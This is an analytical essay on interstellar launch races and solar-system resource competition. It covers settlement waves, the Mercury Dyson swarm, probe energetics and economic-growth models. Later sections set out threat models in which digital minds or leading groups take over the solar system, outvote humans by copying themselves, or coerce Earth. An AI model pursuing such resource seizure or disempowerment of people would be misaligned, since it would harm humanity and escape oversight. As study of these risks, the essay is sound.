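We therefore cannot tell from the race whether the stayers would be friendly to humans, but they would probably be builders. In Hanson's account, stayers come to dominate a region by developing an oasis enough to resist invasion and then settling its neighbours. Others might prefer to leave their surroundings natural, but they would hold little territory.

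A second wave of colonists could also come to a region after the first. The correspondent who wrote to Hanson about squatters expected some squatters to follow soon after the pioneers. In his 1998 paper, Hanson considers a slower wave of colonists with different preferences, who use whatever grew too slowly to interest the first wave. This second wave could start from the same place as the first and, at 79 per cent of its speed, would reach about half the volume, because volume depends on the cube of speed.

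Hanson wanted to predict what most of the settled universe would look like, so he could reasonably ignore a much slower wave of settlement. People on Earth could not ignore it, because the waves would start there. A wave moving at a tenth of the first wave's speed would fill only a thousandth of the volume, but that thousandth would include the solar system and its neighbours. Settlers in the second wave would come for the resources that the first wave had left behind.

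### Earth as an occupied oasis

According to Hanson, anyone defending an oasis has an advantage because travel between stars takes so many resources. That reason would not apply to humans in the home system, even though they occupied it first, because competitors who started from Earth would not have to cross interstellar space to reach them. The competitors' factories might be in the same countries where humans live, and a base on the Moon would be 1.3 light-seconds away.

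Whoever controlled the solar system after the first colonists left would have the advantage. If humans controlled it, colonists who changed their minds and came back would struggle to dislodge them. If a group of digital minds controlled it, that group could repel outsiders just as easily, so humans could not count on friendlier colonists from another star to rescue them.

Even interstellar distance might not protect Earth from long-range weapons. Hanson thinks these could be affordable, though they would probably destroy an oasis without letting the attacker use its resources. He notes that distant targets can evade them more easily by moving unpredictably, and that colonies might also try to hide. A planet cannot dodge or hide, and everyone who left the home system would know Earth's orbit.

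Some evidence from ecology suggests that early occupants can keep their territory. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* explains that species specialised for their surroundings usually resist invaders while those surroundings stay the same, but may lose out after a disturbance such as a hurricane. The paper leaves open whether this applies to settlers in space. If it does, it should not reassure humans much, because industry spreading through the solar system would be an enormous disturbance. The paper's simulation cannot test this, because it assumes for simplicity that parasitic civilisations never try to colonise a planet where intelligent life has already evolved.

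### Why fast minds might stay close together

Some competitors would have good reasons to stay near one another. Hanson observes in the 2008 chapter that communicating locally takes far fewer resources than communicating over long distances, so a mind can stay coherent more easily if its parts are close together. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, points out that a signal takes the same physical time to arrive however fast the minds at each end are running. Faster minds experience more time while they wait, so the same two places seem farther apart to them.

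For a digital mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human, one second of physical time feels like nearly 17 minutes. The table gives the time between asking a question and receiving an answer, if signals travel at light speed and the other mind replies immediately.

| Distance to the other mind | Physical wait | Wait as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway around Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
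| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Earth to the Sun | 16.6 minutes | 11.6 days |
| The Sun to Neptune | 8.3 hours | 11.4 months |
| The Sun to Proxima Centauri | 8.4 years | 8,400 years |

Two such minds could have a slow conversation between Earth and the Moon. Between neighbouring stars, each would experience a wait for a reply longer than the time since writing was invented. To get a reply within one day of experienced time, they would have to be within about 13 million kilometres of each other, less than a tenth of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

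This could matter a lot to minds that live by trade. Moravec imagines a market in which digital minds sell their work for memory and computing time, some as engineers or artists and others as agents or banks. Minds that cannot earn enough shrink and disappear. A mind that left for another star would lose access to most of these services until its colony could provide them.

Moravec also expects the frontier to shrink as a share of the settled region, so that success depends increasingly on making better use of matter that somebody already holds. Geometry supports the first claim. If the frontier is the outermost 10 light-years of a sphere, it contains 27 per cent of the volume when the radius is 100 light-years, but only 3 per cent when it is 1,000. Even if selection entirely determined behaviour at the frontier, most minds might eventually live elsewhere.

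Hanson's model assumes that future oases will have no economies of scale, which are one of the main reasons people gather in cities. He notes that these economies have let people far behind frontiers compete well with frontier people in recent times. If digital minds were more productive in large communities, growth in the home system might stay high for longer, and competitors would have less reason to launch.

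However, digital minds could stay near each other without staying near Earth. A community could move together to an orbit closer to the Sun, where it would have more power, and still keep communication delays short. Earth's main attraction might be that the first data centres, suppliers and customers were already there. Delay would not deter everyone from going to the stars either, since a group could travel together or spend the journey switched off. Moravec says a thousand years in passive storage might seem like no time at all.

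A digital mind could also both leave Earth and stay, by copying itself. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave one copy on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while another left for space. Without such a limit, a mind could keep as many copies on Earth as it could afford to run. Unlike a human family that emigrates and leaves its house empty, a digital mind that launches a copy of itself frees no room on Earth.

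### Compact civilisations

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) goes further and argues that advanced civilisations would generally stay compact. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars, with a "city-state", which mainly uses the resources of its own planetary system and concentrates on using them better. A city-state might also bring resources home from nearby systems. He argues that delays, limited bandwidth and noise would make a civilisation less efficient beyond a certain size.

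He adds that interstellar travel is unlikely ever to be cheap, and that a civilisation would not have to leave when its star runs out of fuel. Fusion converts less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, whereas the gravitational field of the star's remnant could supply at least ten times as much. A very efficient civilisation could live on this energy for an extremely long time, so it might explore other stars without having to move to one.

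Ćirković's argument about motives is less convincing. He expects digital minds to lose the urge to multiply and fill all available space, because natural selection gave biological creatures that urge for reasons that would no longer apply. But Hanson's selection effect doesn't depend on a biological urge, so a few expanding groups could take over the frontier even if nearly every digital mind preferred to stay at home. Ćirković also argues that city-states have been far more common than empires in history, though he admits this is his weakest evidence. The absence of a visible galactic empire gives his view some support, but it could also mean advanced civilisations are very rare.

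The two arguments are compatible if some minds leave and others stay. Ćirković calls his two models extreme and expects real civilisations to mix them. He thinks even an expanding civilisation would probably leave some agents behind to manage long-term resources and large engineering projects. These are the slow-yielding resources that Hanson's colonists abandon.

A compact civilisation around the Sun might be a worse neighbour for humans than an expanding one. Ćirković defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its home system, and he imagines it becoming so efficient that it wastes almost no light. He sees it as an advantage of these compact "city-states" that they never have to decide whether to displace life on other worlds. But a city-state based in our solar system would have to decide whether to displace life on Earth.

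### Whether departures would empty the home system

Departures would remove some competitors, probably including those most determined to win the race. The home system would be left empty only if every group went, kept no copies or working machinery there, and had no successors. If twenty groups were competing and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of leaving completely, the chance that all twenty would go is about 12 per cent. Selection at the frontier could not raise that chance, because it does not remove anyone who stays at home.

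A single group could fill the space the others had left. If its industry began at a millionth of the size of theirs and doubled every year, it would catch up in twenty years, or in four centuries if it doubled every twenty years. It would face less opposition than before because its strongest rivals would be light-years away, and most of the rock and sunlight they hadn't used would still be here. The departure of some competitors is therefore very weak evidence that the space near Earth would stay empty. Humans would be safe only if the groups that stayed had some reason to leave Earth alone, and a race to the stars does not provide one.

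## How much of the solar system a launch race would use first

The main argument that a launch race would deplete the solar system is that the racers must build there before they leave. Each craft needs metal and energy, and the launchers need much more. A rival with a larger industry can send more craft at higher speeds.

Estimates of how much a launch race would use range from less than half an hour of sunlight to more hydrogen than all the planets contain. The range comes mainly from different assumptions about the size of the craft, the dust on the way and how rivals would behave.

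### Why colonists would build before leaving

Result 2 of Hanson's 1998 paper is that frontier colonists who face constant mortality do not launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Result 9 concerns a travelling wave, a pattern of settlement so far from its origin that the front is almost flat and keeps its shape as it moves. Everywhere in such a wave, colonists launch only while local growth is slowing, and their seeds land only where the risk per light-year is rising.

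Result 2 follows the same reasoning as the worked example, where a colony left once waiting another year would add no more distance than its average year so far. While the growth rate is rising, each year adds more distance than the one before, so the gain from waiting can fall to the average only after growth begins to slow.

Hanson applies both results to our solar system. If the first colonists roughly follow the strategies of a leading edge or a travelling wave, they should not leave "in earnest" until growth here begins to slow. He points out that economic growth has tended to speed up over history, so that trend would have to reverse first. It is a strong assumption that the first colonists would follow these strategies, since they would launch before any selection and from the very centre of the wave. A group that feared attack might also launch a few craft much earlier.

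While it waits, a colony in the model puts all its output into growth. It uses the best resources first, such as asteroids that combine useful elements with plenty of sunlight. Its growth slows because it has to turn to poorer resources as these run out.

Growth can slow well before a colony exhausts its oasis, however, and how much it uses before leaving depends on the growth curve. On the invented curve used earlier, a colony left after building up only a millionth of what it eventually could have. On another invented curve, a colony takes fifty years to set up, then has one seed's worth of resources and starts growing by 10 per cent a year. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the oasis in use, reaching 5 per cent when half is in use. If the oasis could supply a trillion seeds, the colony does best to leave after about 310 years, when it is using a sixth of the oasis. If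 set-up took 200 years, it would do best to stay until it was using 43 per cent.

Growth could also slow because engineers had run out of improvements, in which case colonists might leave while most of the home system was still untouched. Hanson's results give good reason to doubt that a race would begin with an immediate exodus, but they do not show how much of the system the racers would use before leaving.

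### A swarm built from Mercury

Hanson suggested that collecting most of a star's light might be too slow for colonists in a hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that it could be very quick. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's present distance. Mercury has about a twentieth of Earth's mass, and if half of its material is suitable, it provides 3.92 kilograms for every square metre of a sphere around the Sun at that distance, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

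The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which receives about nine billion watts of sunlight. The panels turn a third of this into useful energy. A tenth of the useful energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest is used for processing or wasted. This is enough to lift about 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material is usable, and it makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Each batch takes another five years to process and put into orbit, and then provides the energy for the next batch.

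With this feedback, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would presumably start work about five years later. Over those 36 years, the total collector area would double every eight months on average.

The calculation assumes that energy is the bottleneck and that automated factories can always keep up. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention difficulties they do not solve, such as how to cool the planet's hot core while taking it apart. But even if such problems made everything ten times slower, the swarm would be complete in under four centuries, with its area growing by about 11 per cent a year. Hanson's colonists would stay for that, since in the earlier example they accept any rate above 2.5 per cent. Sunlight may therefore be a resource they would use quickly, like the kindling in his wildfire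 comparison, rather than slowly, like a trunk.

A swarm like this would use about 0.01 per cent of the mass of the planets, all of it from an uninhabited world, so nobody would need to mine Earth. The danger to people on Earth would come from the loss of sunlight.

### The energy to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether one solar system could send craft to every galaxy within reach. They consider four designs, each carrying a 30-gram payload that includes an AI and manipulator arms. Three use rockets to slow down on arrival, while the fourth relies on the expansion of the universe to remove most of its speed. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable energy, and half of that goes into moving the craft.

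| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Launch speed | Bright galaxies within reach | Craft launched | Time using the full swarm | Time with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
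| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The figures agree when recalculated, apart from a misprint in the preprint that makes the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram craft ten times too high. The total uses the correct value. The "six hours" in the title refers to the fusion design, which needs the most energy but reaches fewer than a fifth as many galaxies as craft launched at 0.99c. On arrival, each craft would have to build a new industry and send a second generation of craft to the individual stars of its galaxy.

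The payload's mass matters more than any other choice. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams by comparison with living things, since a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree from its surroundings. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a conservative 1980 design for a self-copying probe. That payload is about 17 million times as massive, which increases the time needed from hours to thousands of years.

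*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a speculative blog post, proposes something in between. It recommends sending between 100 and 1,000 craft to each galaxy, or trillions in total, each with a mass of about 50 tonnes, most of it shielding. A trillion such craft at 0.9c would have as much kinetic energy as the Sun radiates in about half a year. Spread over a few thousand years, the whole programme would use around 0.1% of the Sun's output. The launcher might be a chain of magnetic stations hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun, or a laser beam, which the post describes as a massive safety hazard to anything else in the solar system.

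By these totals, a launch seems to need very few resources, which weakens the depletion view. A competitor with 30-gram payloads would not even need the whole swarm. Launching with one per cent of it would take 25 days instead of six hours, but expanding from one per cent to the full swarm would take more than four years at the average rate of growth, so leaving early would be faster. With a 500-tonne payload, however, launching with one per cent of the swarm would take over a million years instead of 11,400. A competitor with craft that heavy would finish the swarm first and then want all of its output for millennia.

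The totals also depend heavily on how much dust lies between the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 31 of the fastest craft must set out for one to survive the longest journey, and round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. With ten times as many grains, each galaxy would require 31 to the tenth power craft, or more than 700 trillion. Even at one kilogram each, craft for all 4.1 billion galaxies would have half the mass of Earth, and the swarm would need over 800 million years to launch them. Armstrong and Sandberg say that dust this dense would make travel beyond our group of galaxies problematic. They also suspect that the Milky Way may contain too much dust for direct launches from the Sun. In that case, the first craft would go to staging points outside the galaxy, and most of the work would happen there.

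### What extra speed requires

Bringing one kilogram to a speed v takes an energy of (γ − 1)c², where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). γ is close to 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. The table compares this energy with the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls today and shows how far each craft would lag behind a flash of light on a journey of 1,000 light-years.

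| Speed | γ | Energy per kilogram | Time at humanity's present power | Lag behind light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 19 minutes | 1,000 years |
| 0.8c | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ joules | 1.4 hours | 250 years |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 13 hours | 10 years |
| 0.999c | 22.4 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules | 44 hours | 1 year |

Going from 0.99c to 0.999c makes a craft less than one per cent faster but takes three and a half times as much energy. Each further nine after the decimal point multiplies the energy by a little more than three. A lone civilisation would probably stop at around 0.99c. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* recommends between 0.9c and 0.99c because, by the cube rule, a craft at 0.99c can already reach 97 per cent of the volume available to light.

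The cube rule holds only for craft that keep up their speed. The expansion of space slows a craft that coasts, and the distances in Armstrong and Sandberg's paper imply that a single launch at 0.99c reaches about 65 per cent of the volume available to light. At 0.5c the share is 2 per cent, but the rule would give 12.5 per cent. Going faster therefore adds more volume than the rule predicts, unless the craft stop to refuel. But the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so extra energy eventually stops helping anyone who is racing only against the expansion of the universe.

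A race against a rival has no such limit. If two craft head for the same star 1,000 light-years away, the one travelling at 0.999c arrives nine years before the one travelling at 0.99c and takes everything. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, its lead would be nine million years.

In *Space races*, Sandberg calculates the maximum speed of such craft. Suppose a competitor turns a fraction f of its mass into craft and converts the rest into energy without loss, which is far beyond any known technology. The craft then reach a speed of c√(1 − f²). With half the mass in craft, they travel at 0.87c. To reach 0.99c, only 14 per cent of the mass can go into craft, and for 0.999c less than 5 per cent, with the rest used as fuel.

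A craft that has to stop with its own rocket also needs extra mass. At 0.87c, each kilogram of payload requires a launch mass of 3.7 kilograms if the rocket converts matter perfectly into light, about 64 tonnes with a very good fusion rocket, and roughly 200 billion tonnes with a fission rocket. Competitors without advanced rockets would therefore have to travel more slowly or brake some other way, perhaps with magnetic fields in the target galaxy.

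Dust also limits how fast a craft can travel. Sandberg takes a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram as a plausible hazard and supposes that a craft can survive an impact if the impact's energy is less than the energy holding the craft's material together. This gives a top speed of about 0.63c for a one-kilogram diamond craft and 0.97c for a ten-kilogram one. Competitors can therefore go faster by making their craft heavier, which uses still more of the home system. At higher speeds, heat from collisions with interstellar gas also becomes a problem. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, though a long, thin craft could go faster.

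### Racing a rival from the same system

*Space races* then considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. If each can see the other's plans, the richer group gets everything. It sends craft of the same mass as the poorer group's to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could send faster craft to only a few targets, but the richer group could do the same and leave the other targets for later.

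The surplus can be small. At 0.99c, one per cent more energy per craft gets a group to a star 1,000 light-years away about two months earlier. If the first to arrive takes the whole system, a two-month lead is worth as much as a lead of a century. Each competitor needs more energy than its rivals have, so it cannot work out how much it needs from the requirements of a launch alone.

Sandberg also shows how a group that starts with fewer resources could arrive first. In his example, one group has 80 per cent of the resources of a solar system. It launches at 0.83c towards a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after only 214 years. To win, it has to spend between seven and forty years collecting resources.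 Sandberg describes the first group's haste as a major strategic mistake, since that group could have claimed the nearby stars itself.

His example concerns neighbouring stars, but the argument is even stronger for planets and sunlight only minutes or hours away. However, collecting resources doesn't help a competitor that takes too long to use them. And once every craft travels at the highest speed that dust and heat allow, more energy cannot make it arrive sooner.

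Recent online debate about races between probes has largely been about whether that speed limit would end the competition for resources. Some argue that it would, because competitors could send enormous numbers of craft at nearly the maximum speed using a tiny part of what they own, and would have no reason to use more. Others argue that competitors could still gain by sending more craft to each target, or by sending armed escorts.

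In a standard economic model of contests, each competitor's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If n equal competitors each choose the amount that is best for them, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. Two competitors therefore spend half the prize's value between them, and ten spend 90 per cent. When the prize is billions of galaxies, this amount is far more than the home system contains, so each competitor would spend everything it had. But if the shares stop changing once all the competitors have reached the speed limit and sent enough craft, they would stop spending at that point, perhaps after they have used a few hours' worth of sunlight.

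Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, because the amount that goes into speed is very small compared with the space that settlers can reach. But an amount that is negligible next to the reachable universe could still be more than the whole solar system contains, including Earth. He allows two exceptions in which launching an enormous number of craft would be rational. One is a journey so dangerous that only a huge fleet would get any craft through. The other is a race at the speed limit, where a competitor sends more craft to raise the chance that one of its own lands first.

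Both exceptions are quite possible in the races that worry people. The energy budget in *Eternity in six hours* is small enough that settlers could leave without first stripping the home system, but rivals might strip it anyway because each wants to be ahead.

Launches that take little energy could also make groups want to stop one another from leaving. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" to most of the universe to prevent smaller groups from escaping its control. If a finished swarm could launch these probes in a few hours, the decisive contest would take place near the Sun, during the decades when competitors were building the collectors.

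### How little is lost by staying to build

Competitors would lose little to the expansion of the universe while they built. Each year, expansion puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach, a loss that Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls rather slow. Light that leaves a year later covers one light-year less, measured in today's distances, so the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by one light-year a year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about three divided by the radius in light-years. *Space races* uses a radius of 15.4 billion light-years, which gives one part in 5.1 billion.

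The 36 years needed to turn Mercury into a swarm would therefore put roughly a hundred galaxies out of reach. Even the 11,400 years of launches with 500-tonne payloads would lose only about two in every million reachable galaxies.

Because the loss is so slow, a civilisation without rivals can spare Earth, but competitors have no reason to leave before they have used everything in the solar system that could improve their craft.

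### Using the Sun itself

If the Sun shines at its present rate for another five billion years, it will release only about one three-thousandth of the energy in its mass. A competitor able to turn matter directly into energy might see the Sun as fuel. It could also turn the Sun's matter into computers, since the maximum number of calculations a computer can do per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. Apart from the Sun, there is very little mass within four light-years.

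Some people expect competitors to turn most of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. They argue that in a race, anyone with more computers can discover better technology and pull further ahead. A single authority with no rivals might be more careful, but it could also want the Sun's matter, because a shining star uses up fuel that nobody can get back.

Pulling apart a uniform ball with the Sun's mass and radius would take about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 19 million years. The real Sun is denser at its centre, so it is more tightly bound, though its own heat would supply part of the energy needed. To finish in 10,000 years, machines would have to supply about 1,900 times the Sun's present power. Fusion could provide it, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 kilograms off the Sun's surface. Getting rid of the waste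 heat might be harder. If even a thousandth of that power escaped as heat, the total energy streaming out from the Sun's position would almost triple.

None of the launches in *Eternity in six hours* would need any of this. Competitors would have more reason to mine the Sun if they sent craft directly to every star instead of waiting for a second generation to spread through each galaxy. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe has around 10²² stars. Sending a one-tonne craft to each at 0.96c would take about six Earth masses of material and energy if competitors could convert mass to energy perfectly. Jupiter alone could supply that fifty times over. If fusion were their only source of energy, they would need about twice Jupiter's mass in hydrogen. That is more than all the planets contain, so competitors would have to mine the Sun, but they would need only about a five-hundredth of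 its mass.

SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues in a speculative forum post that a long-lived AI would remove mass from the Sun to make its hydrogen last, since lighter stars burn much more slowly, and that the dimmer Sun would freeze life on Earth. This reason for taking the Sun apart would matter more to an owner who can wait than to one in a race. Sandberg likewise notes that using resources too early could reduce what can be achieved with them by a factor of 10³⁰, because computation will need less energy once the universe is colder.

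Critics of mining the Sun reply that competitors could leave it alone and lose very little. A swarm too thin to notice from Earth could power craft to the nearest stars, and settlers could dismantle those stars instead. Travelling to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light would take eight and a half years. A civilisation without rivals could easily accept that delay, but a competitor whose rival was already mining the Sun might lose the race because of it. Each competitor could therefore safely hold back only if the others did too.

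## How competition for the solar system could weaken human control

Whoever collected the most sunlight and rock before launching would also become the strongest power near Earth. People on Earth could therefore lose control of their planet before anyone dimmed the Sun, even if no one wished them harm.

### From unclaimed resources to cheap coercion

Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with access to space could outgrow the others until it could coerce them with little loss to itself. This would begin when populations of robots and digital minds grew so fast that unclaimed resources, above all those in space, became far more important to the economy and military strategy. While two societies were about equal, a war would do great damage to both, and each could gain more safely by growing than by fighting. Later, the stronger one might be able to get its way just by threatening the other.

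Existing borders would do little to prevent this, because a state could respect them all and still end up owning almost everything in the solar system. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. They offer all these propositions tentatively and without calculations. The argument works only if some societies are shut out of space or arrive late, and if a large economy in space can turn its size into power over people on the ground.

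They also suggest that conquest could become more profitable. An invader who kills a country's workers destroys most of its production, but one who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over the production.

Humans might also lose control through ordinary politics. If digital minds could vote, whoever copied them fastest could win elections. A million digital voters who doubled every month would outnumber all living humans in a little over a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a slower route, in which people willingly hand one task after another to more competent AI systems until governments and economies no longer need human participation. A race would add to the pressure to hand over decisions, since a state that waited for human approval would fall behind one that didn't.

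### Two economies that start equal

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One stays on Earth, where a hard limit stops its growth. The other expands in space and doubles every year. After 10 years the economy in space is 1,024 times as large as the one on Earth, and after 20 years about a million times as large.

A doubling time of one year is an assumption, but other people have proposed it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative post, uses it as an estimate for machines, factories and other physical capital once AI can replace human labour. The result depends heavily on this figure:

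| Doubling time in space | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 years | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5 years | 4 | 16 |

If the economy in space doubled every year, after ten years it could match Earth's entire output by spending about a tenth of 1 per cent of its own, and after twenty years by spending about a millionth. Coercion could therefore take only a tiny share of its output.

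Slow growth on Earth would make little difference. If Earth's economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the economy in space would still be about 580,000 times as large after 20 years. Earth could keep up for longer if its economy also doubled every year until it needed all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Starting from humanity's present power use, that would take thirteen or fourteen years, depending on the estimate, and the two economies would stay equal for that long. By the twentieth year, the one in space would be roughly 60 to 130 times as large.

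The illustration leaves out trade, which could make people on Earth much richer even as their share of the total shrank. If minds in space always spent 1 per cent of their income on things that only Earth could supply, Earth's earnings from those sales would grow as fast as the space economy. Nobody knows whether Earth would have anything to sell that they would want on that scale and could not make themselves.

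It also assumes that nobody on Earth owns any of the growing economy. If people on Earth held 1 per cent of it, their share after ten years would be worth ten times the whole economy they had at the start. The two economies would still be very unequal, but people on Earth would own part of the larger one.

### Whether growth on Earth would settle the matter first

Some people who study space governance divide the competition into three stages. Competitors would first fight for control of Earth, through self-replicating machines or the most powerful AI. If nobody won, they would compete for the solar system by building a Dyson swarm to capture the Sun's energy. If several competitors still shared that energy afterward, the competition would spread to the galaxy. On this view, the competition is unlikely to reach the third stage. A group that headed straight for another star would have to launch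 without a swarm's energy, and a rival that stayed to build one could overtake it or interfere with its launch.

Others reply that there is so much room for growth on Earth that one competitor might win before industry in space amounts to much. The case for this depends on how growth behaves. If two economies double at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI lets an economy turn its output directly into more labour, which then produces more output, its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Forethought models this with the equation

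Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output at time t, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose a trading bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output, everyone else has 40 per cent, and the two sides do not trade. By the time the bloc has grown 16-fold, everyone else has grown by a factor of only 2.7, and the bloc's share has risen to 90 per cent. When the bloc has grown 196-fold, it has 99 per cent.

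If energy use rose in step with output, the whole world would by then use energy equal to only about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The larger bloc in this model could therefore win without leaving the planet.

However, the model is very simple, and Forethought raises several objections to it. A country with less than half of world output could not win this way, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, but Forethought thinks an AI lead could take it past half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable shift would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

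Technology also spreads, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. Countries behind the leader can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

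A commenter in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an online discussion of the post, expected secrets to leak much less once AI systems had replaced the people who knew them. The commenter argued that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

A single company might do it too. Forethought imagines one that controls the best AI and has $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would exceed the rest of the world's within nine months. Forethought first considered such fast growth unlikely, but later added a note calling it more plausible. If the capital doubled every year, this would take almost nine years, and rivals would probably have caught up with the company's AI by then.

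Space could still matter if one competitor pulled ahead on Earth. Its advantage might not last, because the others would catch up once it ran out of technology to discover. Forethought argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. A competitor that was losing on Earth might instead use space to overtake the leader. Even a thousandth of a complete Dyson swarm would collect over two million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

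### What a head start is worth

Forethought leaves open how much of the solar system a country with 60 per cent of world output would get. It might get only 60 per cent, in which case its lead would last but not grow, or it might get nearly everything.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, the collector area doubles about every eight months on average. As a rough illustration of a race, suppose two competitors build at this rate, with enough material for both, until together they capture all the Sun's light. If they start on the same day with 60 and 40 per cent of the equipment, they finish with the same shares of the sunlight.

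A difference in starting dates has a much bigger effect. If the two start with equal equipment but one begins a year earlier, it has 2.8 times as many collectors as its rival throughout and ends up with 74 per cent of the sunlight. With a four-year lead, it has 64 times as many and ends up with more than 98 per cent. Starting with 60 per cent of the equipment gives a smaller advantage than a five-month head start.

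Competitors who understood this would try not to wait even a year, so long leads might be rare among groups with similar technology. A group could gain one by keeping a discovery secret or by starting while its rivals were busy with a war. It might also hide its work for a while, since the early stages of building a swarm could look like ordinary asteroid mining. Arriving first might not secure the sunlight, however, because collectors close to the Sun cast shadows on those farther out. A latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build closer in and take sunlight from an existing swarm. Earth would be farther out than either swarm, so people there could lose sunlight even if they took no part in the contest.

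*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a race for these resources to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology. The Russian state is still powerful today, largely because of that land. The comparison supports the claim that a temporary lead in technology can become a lasting lead in resources. It is less useful as an example of peaceful growth, since people already lived in much of the land Russia took. The pace would also be very different, since Russia took about 350 years to grow 50-fold, while an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than six.

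The paper also predicts that competition will favor the least careful countries. Countries that protect the environment or the welfare of digital minds may grow more slowly than those that protect neither, and may drop their protections to keep up. The paper suggests that authoritarian states might gain on democracies if they can save and reinvest more of their output. If so, the societies that come to dominate the solar system might be those that have shown the least concern for Earth's environment or for what their own people want.

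### Keeping rivals out of space

A competitor that got into space first might try to stop others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, examines whether debris in Earth orbit could do this. When objects in orbit collide, they break into fragments that cause more collisions. Above a certain density, debris could keep increasing even without new launches, which is known as Kessler syndrome.

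An accidental debris runaway would be very bad for satellites but would probably not trap anyone on Earth, because a satellite stays among the debris for years while a departing rocket passes through in minutes. By the note's estimate, debris at present levels would destroy about one departing rocket in two million. After a severe runaway, on pessimistic assumptions, about 22 per cent of launches would fail, so getting one craft through would take 1.28 attempts on average.

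Deliberately filling Earth's orbits with debris could do more damage, but Forethought thinks departing rockets would probably still get through eventually, because engineers could give them better shields. Other countries would also probably notice and resist, and might launch their own craft while they still could. A competitor strong enough to defeat all of them could have taken over the world without using debris.

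A commenter in *Could space debris block access to outer space*, an online discussion of this research, thought a first mover was more likely to use debris to make catching up expensive than to trap civilisation on Earth. The commenter thought it even more likely that debris would lead to conflict, or result from it, for more ordinary national security reasons. Forethought adds that governments use satellites to check compliance with arms control agreements, so losing them could make a surprise attack more tempting.

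A competitor could also keep rivals on the ground by attacking launch sites or rockets in flight. The research note says this could be far more effective than creating debris, but doesn't examine it. A competitor wouldn't need to block anyone if it could grow fast enough to take most of the resources before the others arrived.

### How near such a race is

States already compete for military advantage in orbit. *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* (Goswami, 2026) describes space warfare as an active front in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. In March 2025 the US Space Force published a planning framework that described control of space as necessary for the success of the US military as a whole. *Embracing orbital warfare* (Elefteriu, 2026) argues that orbital warfare has already begun, in the form of spying, threats and manoeuvres that stop short of open fighting.

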